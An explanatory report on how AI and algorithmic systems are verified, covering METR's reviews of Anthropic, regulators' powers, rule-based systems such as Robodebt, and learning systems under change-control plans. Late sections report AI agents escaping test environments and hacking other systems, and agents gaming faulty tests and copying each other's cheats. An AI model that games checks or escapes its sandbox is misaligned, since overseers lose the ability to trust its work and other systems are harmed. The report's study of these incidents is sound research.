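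METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. They can examine the benchmark scores and try other assumptions, but they can't check METR's view that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, because the redactions removed the reasons for it. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't give a second opinion on that evidence, though it is the kind for which one is most useful.

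Outside reviews don't always involve this much redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The later assessment, though, concerned the companies' most valuable secret, how to make research go faster.

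In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that the evidence behind risk assessments should be published. She accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks those scientists should be able to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should spend more of their effort producing evidence.

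Anthropic's reason for the redactions still has some force. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing how to speed it up could increase the danger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. One remedy would be to show the hidden evidence to a second independent team. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, would rather have a redacted report than none, but suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress should subpoena the company and read the full version. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

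### Reviewers inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace for the team's six members. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. That is a considerable improvement on the terms of the misalignment review. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

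Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes. It also still decides whether to release a model and writes the thresholds that METR checks. The August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. METR can say that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but it can't require the company to act.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and called embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow development. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The comparison fails on this point because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

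Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but METR still needs companies to invite it back.

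METR's conduct since then counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published a finding that the company may have crossed a warning threshold, which friendly reviewers might have kept quiet about. But reviewers can also be biased in which questions they think to ask, and one unwelcome finding can't rule that out. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because even a fully independent METR couldn't stop a release.

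### What public authorities can do

Unlike METR, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

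The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale in Europe but not the tests in which the incidents happened.

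The UK government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test AI models but no legal right to do so, so it relies on companies' agreement. These tests have produced important evidence, such as the runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will learn of incidents, or that anyone will act if it and a company disagree about safety.

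The committee therefore lists among its ten gaps the lack of statutory access to models, of independent verification, and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. It also wants evidence of safety before release and mandatory reporting of incidents. These measures depend on each other to some extent. For example, inspectors with access but no power to halt deployment would be in much the same position as METR. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British power to halt deployment could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a company from training the model in California.

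The United States has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, as Chan and Huamani report. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and risk controls. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

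A company can't simply refuse a subpoena, so the agency has access that METR doesn't. But the agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suits some failures better than others. If a company said that a filter ran on every conversation and it didn't, the agency could compare the statement with the facts. Deception would be much harder to charge if a company openly released a dangerous model and promised nothing. The agency would then have to argue that the release was unfair, with no official limit on risk to judge it by.

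California's law SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that promises to pause "as appropriate" can hardly break its promise, so the law may give companies a reason to word their policies vaguely. The fine is also small for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, which takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes.

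### Self-assessment or independent verification

One argument for letting developers assess themselves is that they know their models better than outsiders do. Anthropic's staff know how they trained a model, which tests went wrong and what the internal data mean, while METR needed 11 weeks to study one question. Self-assessment can also be faster. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic's report, and by then Anthropic had published its own safety documentation for two newer models. Medical-device regulators reduce a similar delay by approving some changes in advance, but they can do this only when the manufacturer can describe the changes.

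Confidentiality is the third consideration. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, and each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely. Having evaluators work on company equipment under agreed rules reduces this risk, but the public then has to rely on what the evaluators choose to publish and are allowed to publish.

But a developer gains from releasing a model and may not notice its own mistakes. Anthropic had experts and good information, yet it was METR that caught the miscounted survey answer and the misleading impression given by "not yet by a factor of 2". Without such reviews, outsiders would know very little. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

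Independent reviewers don't have to repeat all of a developer's work. Suppose a risk report makes 100 factual claims and eight are wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one error, and can then check the rest more closely. The developer does most of the work, but can't know which claims the reviewer will choose. An embedded team could do this before a release instead of months afterwards, though Anthropic could still go ahead with the release before the team finished.

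## Systems that follow fixed rules

A reviewer can read the rules of a system that follows fixed rules, so she can settle some doubts about it much more easily than with a learned model. But governments and companies have done serious damage with rules that their own staff could read.

### Reading a small set of rules

Suppose the hospital chooses the rule-based sepsis alert, and its doctors expand the earlier rule into three:

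- **Fever rule:** alert if temperature is above 38.3 °C, heart rate is above 90 and systolic blood pressure is below 100.
- **Lactate rule:** alert if blood lactate, which often rises when tissues get too little oxygen, is above 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).
- **Surgery rule:** do not alert within 24 hours of an operation, because surgery itself often raises temperature and heart rate.

These rules depend on five yes-or-no conditions, so the reviewer can list all 32 possible combinations. The software should alert in nine of them, and no rule calls for an alert in 14. In the other nine, the surgery rule forbids an alert that another rule requires. For example, a patient might have had an operation six hours ago and have a lactate level of 5. Whether the software alerts a nurse then depends on which rule the programmer happened to put first. The doctors probably didn't mean to silence this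 alert, since their reason for the surgery rule had nothing to do with lactate.

To find gaps, the reviewer asks a doctor whether each of the 14 silent combinations should be silent. One combination is a fast heart rate and low blood pressure without fever or raised lactate. Some people with sepsis, especially older people, never develop a fever, so the rules would miss those with this combination.

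The list misses some gaps because it allows each condition to be only true or false. If nobody has measured a patient's lactate, a condition that depends on it is neither. Many programs treat a comparison with a missing value as false, which would give an untested patient the same result as a healthy one.

Once the alert is in use, the hospital can record the readings, the rule that applied and the software version, so a nurse can trace any decision. The effects of a repair are also easy to limit. If the doctors let the surgery rule cancel only the fever rule, eight of the nine conflicts become alerts and the other 24 combinations keep their results. By contrast, retraining a learned model to fix one problem could change its output for any patient.

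### From testing branches to proving properties

Programmers often measure branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that at least one test has run. If the original program checks for surgery first, then fever, then lactate, four test patients can cover every branch. But if the test patient who has just had surgery is otherwise well, all four tests pass without revealing the conflict. Full branch coverage means only that each branch has run at least once, perhaps on an easy case.

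Testers could run all 32 combinations, but the number doubles with every added condition. Twenty conditions give about a million combinations, which a computer can run quickly. Sixty give more than a billion billion, which would take over 36,000 years to run at a million tests a second.

A proof can cover every combination without running each one. Suppose the hospital wants to prove that every patient with a recorded lactate above 4 gets an alert. For the original program, software that searches for counterexamples would find the patient who has just had surgery. For the corrected program, the proof is that a lactate above 4 triggers the lactate rule and no other rule can cancel it. This holds for every temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, whereas tests that find no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

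However, the proof covers only the number the software receives. If the laboratory began reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre, a healthy level of 1 mmol/L would arrive as 9 and set off the alert. The proof would still be valid, but the false alarms would soon lead nurses to ignore the alert.

Engineers used proof on a much larger scale for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical part of the train-control software using the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract mathematical description and turn it into a program step by step. *Météor* (Behm et al., 1999) reports about 27,800 proofs for 86,000 lines of code.

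The engineers proved that every operation preserved stated conditions on the software's data, and that each more detailed version of the program was consistent with the version before it. Later testing found no errors in the proved software. The proofs did not cover whether the original description included everything needed to keep passengers safe, or whether the brakes would work. Other engineers had to check both by review and testing.

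### Robodebt: a rule that worked as written

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. By law, the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave income for a whole year. When recipients didn't supply payslips or other details, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings.

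Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights when she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$50. The scheme would therefore demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

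Averaging is accurate for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. The assumption of steady income was therefore least reliable for the people the government applied it to. A tester who checked only whether the software divided correctly would have missed this problem.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

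The scheme also removed a risk control. Officials had previously treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and often contacted employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Rules that are harmless separately can also cause damage together. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital tried to fill 212 customer orders, and its software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the firm traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

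The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the loss to a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but they did not retest it. In 2012, they wrote new code and reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

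A technician installed the new code on seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

A reviewer could have read every line of the new code without finding this fault, because it depended on old code that was still on the eighth server. Comparing checksums across the servers would have revealed the difference. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

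Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* lists failures that the SEC found, including that the firm had not linked the account receiving the trades to automated controls on its total financial exposure. Such controls could have stopped the trading early, regardless of which code was running.

### What Dutch auditors found

Governments apply fixed rules on a large scale. Software based on Dutch benefits law calculates €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A faulty rule that affected 1% of those households would reach 57,000.

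The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and runs its services, tested nine government algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It used its framework from *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management, and ethics. An algorithm passed if the organisation using it had taken measures against the risk on every important element, and failed if a high risk remained on even one.

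| What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Data exchange | Passed |
| Flags welfare payments for checking | Data exchange | Passed |
| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Assesses claims for state pensions | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT management |
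| Assesses claims for Covid business support | Risk classification | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Search function | Failed on several aspects |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed on several aspects |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Learning system | Failed on several aspects |

The Court classed the first seven as technically simple. Three of those passed, and neither of the complex ones did. The Court had chosen algorithms that it thought were likely to be used improperly, so these results don't give a failure rate for the whole government.

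Most of the failures concerned management. Six of the nine organisations didn't know whether only the right staff could open or change the algorithm. Checking the rules is much less reassuring if an unknown number of people can change them afterwards.

The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), reports that the auditors could usually examine the models and explain in outline how they worked. But the agency that used the photograph checker had outsourced it without clear agreements, so the agency couldn't tell whether the checker rejected some groups' photographs more often.

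These results don't establish that the rules were sound. Most of the organisations had not checked for bias, so the Netherlands Court of Audit couldn't rule it out. Some also took the absence of error messages as a guarantee that their software was working. Much of the framework concerns management, so it is best suited to finding management failures.

The minister responsible for digital policy asked officials whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and accepted their assurance that the algorithms could. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the replies from the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with the minister's promise to fix the problems.

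The Court has continued to examine algorithms, usually three a year, according to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). In a wider survey, the Court counted 433 government AI systems and found that about half had not been properly assessed for dangers (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Only 5% were in the public register.

One of its 2026 audits concerned Dutch customs, which uses thousands of simple profiles to select shipments for inspection. Hundreds of them target military goods and civilian goods with military uses. Customs chooses the indicators itself, and the profiles do not learn from data. In *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), the Court reported that some of the profiles it examined had flagged one shipment or none in 2024. Another was set up wrongly, and the mistake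 caused all but one of its hits.

Customs evaluated these profiles mainly by counting hits and inspections, without looking at what inspectors found. So it didn't know whether the rules worked, even though it had written them and could read every one.

The police did better on a system called iTrechter, which scans data from sources such as number-plate cameras for suspicious patterns. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its 2026 audit of the justice ministry, the Court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. But they had not carried out a legally required privacy assessment, and they did not systematically track what the hits led to. The software was also outdated, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

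### What inspection can settle before release

Before a fixed rule-based system goes into use, reviewers can determine what it will do with any given input, whether its rules conflict and, often, whether a rule is lawful. With a proof, they can also establish whether the program matches its specification. In Robodebt, a lawyer needed only the rule and the statute to see the problem, but the government went ahead despite the warning. Better inspection would have achieved little unless someone had the power to act on the findings.

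Inspecting the rules can't show how well they work in practice. Even if the hospital proved that every recorded lactate above 4 produces an alert, it would still need patient records to learn how many sepsis patients have a lower level, and a trial on the wards to learn whether nurses respond to the alerts.

A review before release also cannot guarantee that the same rules will keep running or remain suitable. Controlling changes is harder for systems that learn after release, but Knight Capital failed to control changes even to code that only people could edit. Rules can also become outdated when nobody edits them. In 2016, an international group of doctors redefined sepsis and dropped older criteria that included temperature and heart rate. An alert built on those criteria would have kept working as before, even though doctors' understanding of what it should detect had changed.

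The Dutch police address this problem by limiting each iTrechter profile to a year of use. The hospital could also give each of its rules an expiry date, so that a doctor has to decide whether the rule still makes sense before renewing it.

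## Systems that go on learning after release

A self-learning sepsis alert can drift from the version reviewers tested without anyone deciding that it should. If it is released in January and retrains every month, the ward is running a different model by February, and by the following January that model is twelve updates past the tested version. A fixed rule has the opposite problem, since it stays the same even when doctors' understanding changes, unless someone edits it.

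Once the model has been updated, the test on 2,000 patients supports the current version only to the extent that this version behaves like the one tested. The checksum that identified the frozen model can't be used to confirm this, because every legitimate update changes it. The updates also depend on new data, which may be unreliable in ways that the original test data were not.

### A feedback loop on the ward

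The alert learns from patient records, and those records depend partly on the alert. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 400 sepsis patients a year take beta blockers, which slow the heart. The alert detects sepsis in 30 of them, and nurses notice six of the ten it misses. The other four get treatment late, and their doctors blame the low blood pressure on a heart problem, so sepsis never appears in these patients' records.

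When the alert retrains on these records, a tenth of the sepsis patients on beta blockers count as examples of patients without sepsis. The new version therefore becomes slower to alert for patients like them. If each retraining lowers the share it catches in proportion to the share mislabelled, and nurses still notice 60% of the missed cases, the decline looks like this:

| Version | Sepsis patients on beta blockers caught | Mislabelled in the records |
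|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 10% |
| After one retraining | 68% | 13% |
| After two | 59% | 17% |
| After three | 49% | 20% |

The losses grow because each version misses more patients, which puts more wrong labels into the data for the next one.

The hospital's figures would understate the problem. If the alert still misses ten of the other 360 sepsis patients, its overall miss rate after three retrainings is 7.6%. About 12 patients a year then get treatment late, above the limit of ten. But the mislabelled patients aren't recorded as sepsis cases, so the recorded miss rate is only 5.7%, below the 6.25% that the safety case allows.

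The alert can also corrupt its data when it works well. If a nurse gives antibiotics early and the patient never develops organ damage, the record may look like a false alarm. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a similar problem with a blood test for cancer. The result changes what patients and doctors do next, so the correct answer may become impossible to observe.

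People may also feed a self-learning system bad data on purpose. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after Twitter users got it to post racist messages, partly by exploiting its ability to learn from conversations. An attacker on the ward would not need many false records if the alert retrained only on the latest month. The hospital has about 33 sepsis patients a month, so ten false records would make up nearly a quarter of the alert's examples of sepsis. If it retrained on ten years of records, they would make up about 0.25%, but the alert would also adapt more slowly to real changes.

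### Forbidding change, or approving each one

The simplest way for a regulator to deal with these problems is to forbid learning in use. Aviation regulators have come close to this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models whose training ends before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" ones. Engineers can still use flight data to improve the software, but they train the new version on the ground and seek approval for it as a design change.

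The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, historically took the same approach and approved only "locked" algorithms. Reviewers can then test a system that won't change, but patients don't benefit from anything it could have learned after release. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a manufacturer kept retraining a simple diagnostic model as new records arrived. The original model had a sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it caught) of 57%, while versions approved under strict tests reached 95%. The original model had only 20 training records, so the simulation exaggerates how much a mature product would gain from learning.

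A regulator can instead allow changes but require a new approval for each important one, as the United States does by default for medical devices. Similarly, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the law's requirements.

Fresh approval suits large, infrequent changes. If the sepsis alert retrains every month and each review takes three months, the ward will always use a version that is at least three months old, and the regulator will have about three applications open at once. The manufacturer might respond by updating less often, even when an update would fix a known fault.

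### Approving a plan in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes in a "predetermined change control plan", which it submits with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

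The FDA's December 2024 edition detailed each part. The agency wanted the manufacturer to propose a limited number of specific changes that it could test, and to state how often they would happen and whether every hospital would get the same version. The methods had to cover data, retraining, testing and the release of updates. The assessment of effects had to consider the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might interact, and their combined effect.

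For the sepsis alert, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model every three months on data from new patients on adult wards. In a test on patients whose records it had not been trained on, each version would have to catch at least 95% of all sepsis cases and at least 90% of cases in patients on beta blockers. It could not raise the number of false alarms by more than a tenth. Extending the alert to the maternity unit would fall outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to apply again.

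The FDA included automatic updates, which it calls "continuous learning", in its guidance, but was cautious about them. It recommended that manufacturers limit what the software could change by itself and discuss such plans with the agency early. If an update failed its test and the manufacturer couldn't resolve the failure, the manufacturer was to record the failure and leave the update out.

The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If they depart from it, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the agency could seize it or seek a court order. This makes a plan more enforceable than most AI companies' safety policies, which the companies write and can rewrite themselves.

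Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how they might adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Regulation of medical devices that use generative AI is less settled. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices, covering topics including risk assessment and monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reports that the paper did not set new policy and that the agency took comments until 19 October.

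### The European rules

The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that goes on learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will keep complying with the law.

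How strict this is depends on who does the assessment. For most of the stand-alone uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring software, providers assess their own systems. A provider could therefore write a vague plan and approve it itself. The FDA's procedure is stronger in this respect, because the agency reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence a learning system's future inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. For the sepsis alert, the provider would need some way to find patients whose sepsis nobody recorded. Article 15 also requires measures against attackers who tamper with training data. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, do not apply yet.

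The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner, on 20 January 2027. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. The manufacturer must have an independent body assess such a component rather than certify it itself.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes as intended. Learning must not lead the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A machine with a software-based safety system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to use these data to show that the machine complies.

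A fixed movement space is a useful limit because inspectors can check it without predicting what the system will learn. If a physical barrier keeps the arm within two metres of its base, the arm can't hit someone three metres away, whatever its software does. The sepsis alert has no equivalent barrier. The hospital could cap how much one update can change the number of alerts, but a version within that cap could still alert for the wrong patients.

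### How small losses add up

A change plan protects patients only if its tests catch harmful updates. These tests usually allow a small margin, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equally good. If the margin is d percentage points and the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, n updates can lower sensitivity by n × d points.

With a margin of one point per update, twelve updates could all pass and still lower an alert's sensitivity from 92% to 80%. The alert would then miss 20% of cases instead of 8%. The hospital's alert starts at 95% and would break its limit if it fell below 93.75%, which could happen with the second update.

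Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse for software, which manufacturers can change quickly and easily. They also note that manufacturers have altered products for reasons other than helping patients, such as to extend patents or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products.

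They simulated a manufacturer that proposed 200 successive versions of a diagnostic model. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on another, and the two measures alternated. The test allowed a margin of five points. These are the averages over 50 runs:

| Policy for approving updates | Versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
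| No updates | 1.0 | 78.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% |
| Compare with the original version | 2.2 | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit total errors | 2.0 | 77.8% |

Comparing each version with the original worked well here, but it can fail once the model has improved, because a new version can lose much of what earlier updates gained and still be better than the original. In another simulation, the proposed versions got better for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The policy of comparing only with the original approved about 43 versions and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%, compared with 79.9% for the strictest policy.

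The FDA's 2024 edition called for testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version. This is better than either comparison alone, but small losses can still add up. Suppose the alert improves from 85% to 95% and then loses one point with each update. Each of the first ten updates leaves it within a point of the previous version and no worse than the original, so the whole gain could disappear without a failed test. Comparing each new version with every earlier approved version would prevent this.

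Decline can also happen by chance. If a manufacturer proposes 20 harmful updates, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A 5% error rate may be acceptable for a single decision, but it offers little protection when the decision is repeated every month.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to limit the chance of error across the whole series of updates. To keep the chance that any of the 20 harmful updates passes at 5%, each test can have only about a 0.25% chance of passing a harmful update. Unless the manufacturer adds patients to each test, it will then reject too many good updates. An 80% chance of approving an update of a given benefit requires slightly more than twice as many patients per test as before.

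Feng and colleagues' strictest policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a moving window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, and the manufacturer gets that part back when the test drops out of the window.

They also simulated a case where every proposed version was a large improvement, to measure how much benefit this caution gives up. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0% when every version was approved untested, 77.1% when each version was compared with the last approved one, 75.3% under the error budget, and 68.2% with no updates. The error budget therefore delayed some good updates but kept more than half of the benefit of learning.

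These protections depend on patients staying roughly the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change frequently, the error budget gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, below the 71.2% from never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that work when the data shift. This is a difficult problem for a hospital whose patients are changing quickly, because those changes are also the main reason to want a learning system.

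Even with stable patients, no automatic policy in the original study could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the whole system every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle updates in between.

A hospital can also monitor the alert for drift, a gradual change in the patients or in how well the alert works. With 33 sepsis patients a month and a miss rate of 5%, the hospital expects one or two misses a month. If it investigates whenever there are four or more in a month, it will have about one false alarm a year. But if the miss rate doubles to 10%, there is only a 42% chance of four or more misses in a given month, so the hospital will take more than two months on average to notice.

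It could get a faster warning by tracking things that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as the number of alerts a day or the share of patients on beta blockers. These figures can show that something has changed but not whether it did any harm. A flu outbreak would probably trigger this warning even if the alert was working well.

Neither kind of monitoring finds sepsis that nobody recorded. To find those cases, doctors have to review patients who triggered no alert, which is expensive. If 20 of 18,000 such patients in a year had sepsis, a random review of 1,000 would find about one case. Reviewing patients who died or went to intensive care would find more cases per hour of work, but it would miss those who recovered without intensive care.

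When monitoring reveals a problem, the hospital can roll the alert back to an earlier version. This is quick if someone has kept that version and checked that it still runs. But the earlier version may no longer suit the ward, for example if the laboratory has since changed its units. Rollback also leaves the training data unchanged, including the records the faulty version helped to mislabel, so the next retraining could bring the fault back. The hospital therefore needs to know which version was running when staff wrote each record, and to correct or exclude the suspect ones.

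### Frozen models that change in use

A frozen model can't get worse through retraining, but a product that uses one can still behave differently because of memory or tools, or because the model is replaced under the same product name. A medical company that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model may not control when that model changes. The law firm Katten notes that the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring both the underlying model and the manufacturer's own model for drift.

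Memory can produce a loop much like the one on the ward. Suppose a hospital chatbot wrongly notes that a patient is allergic to penicillin. It recommends another antibiotic, the doctor prescribes it, and the chatbot later takes the prescription as confirmation of the allergy. The model's parameters never change. The duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4) applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and it is unclear whether a frozen model with a growing memory counts. If it doesn't count, a provider could avoid the duty while having the same problem.

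Models that work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, can also pick up behaviour from each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how fraudulent mathematical proofs spread through a library the agents shared. One agent saved the method in its own memory to use later.

It is hard to tell from such incidents how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another case, in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board, and points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. To separate influence from an existing inclination to cheat, researchers need an experiment in which some agents see the cheating and similar agents don't.

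### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The experiments used six leading commercial models, all with fixed parameters. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke either prohibition to make the faulty test pass.

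Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

A reviewer who had tested the model alone would therefore have measured a 7% cheating rate and approved a system that cheats more than 90% of the time under other conditions. A clean test of single agents could not have ruled this out, however large it was.

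In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 single agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of the 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it. Developers might easily change a sentence like that without thinking of it as a safety change.

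Models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

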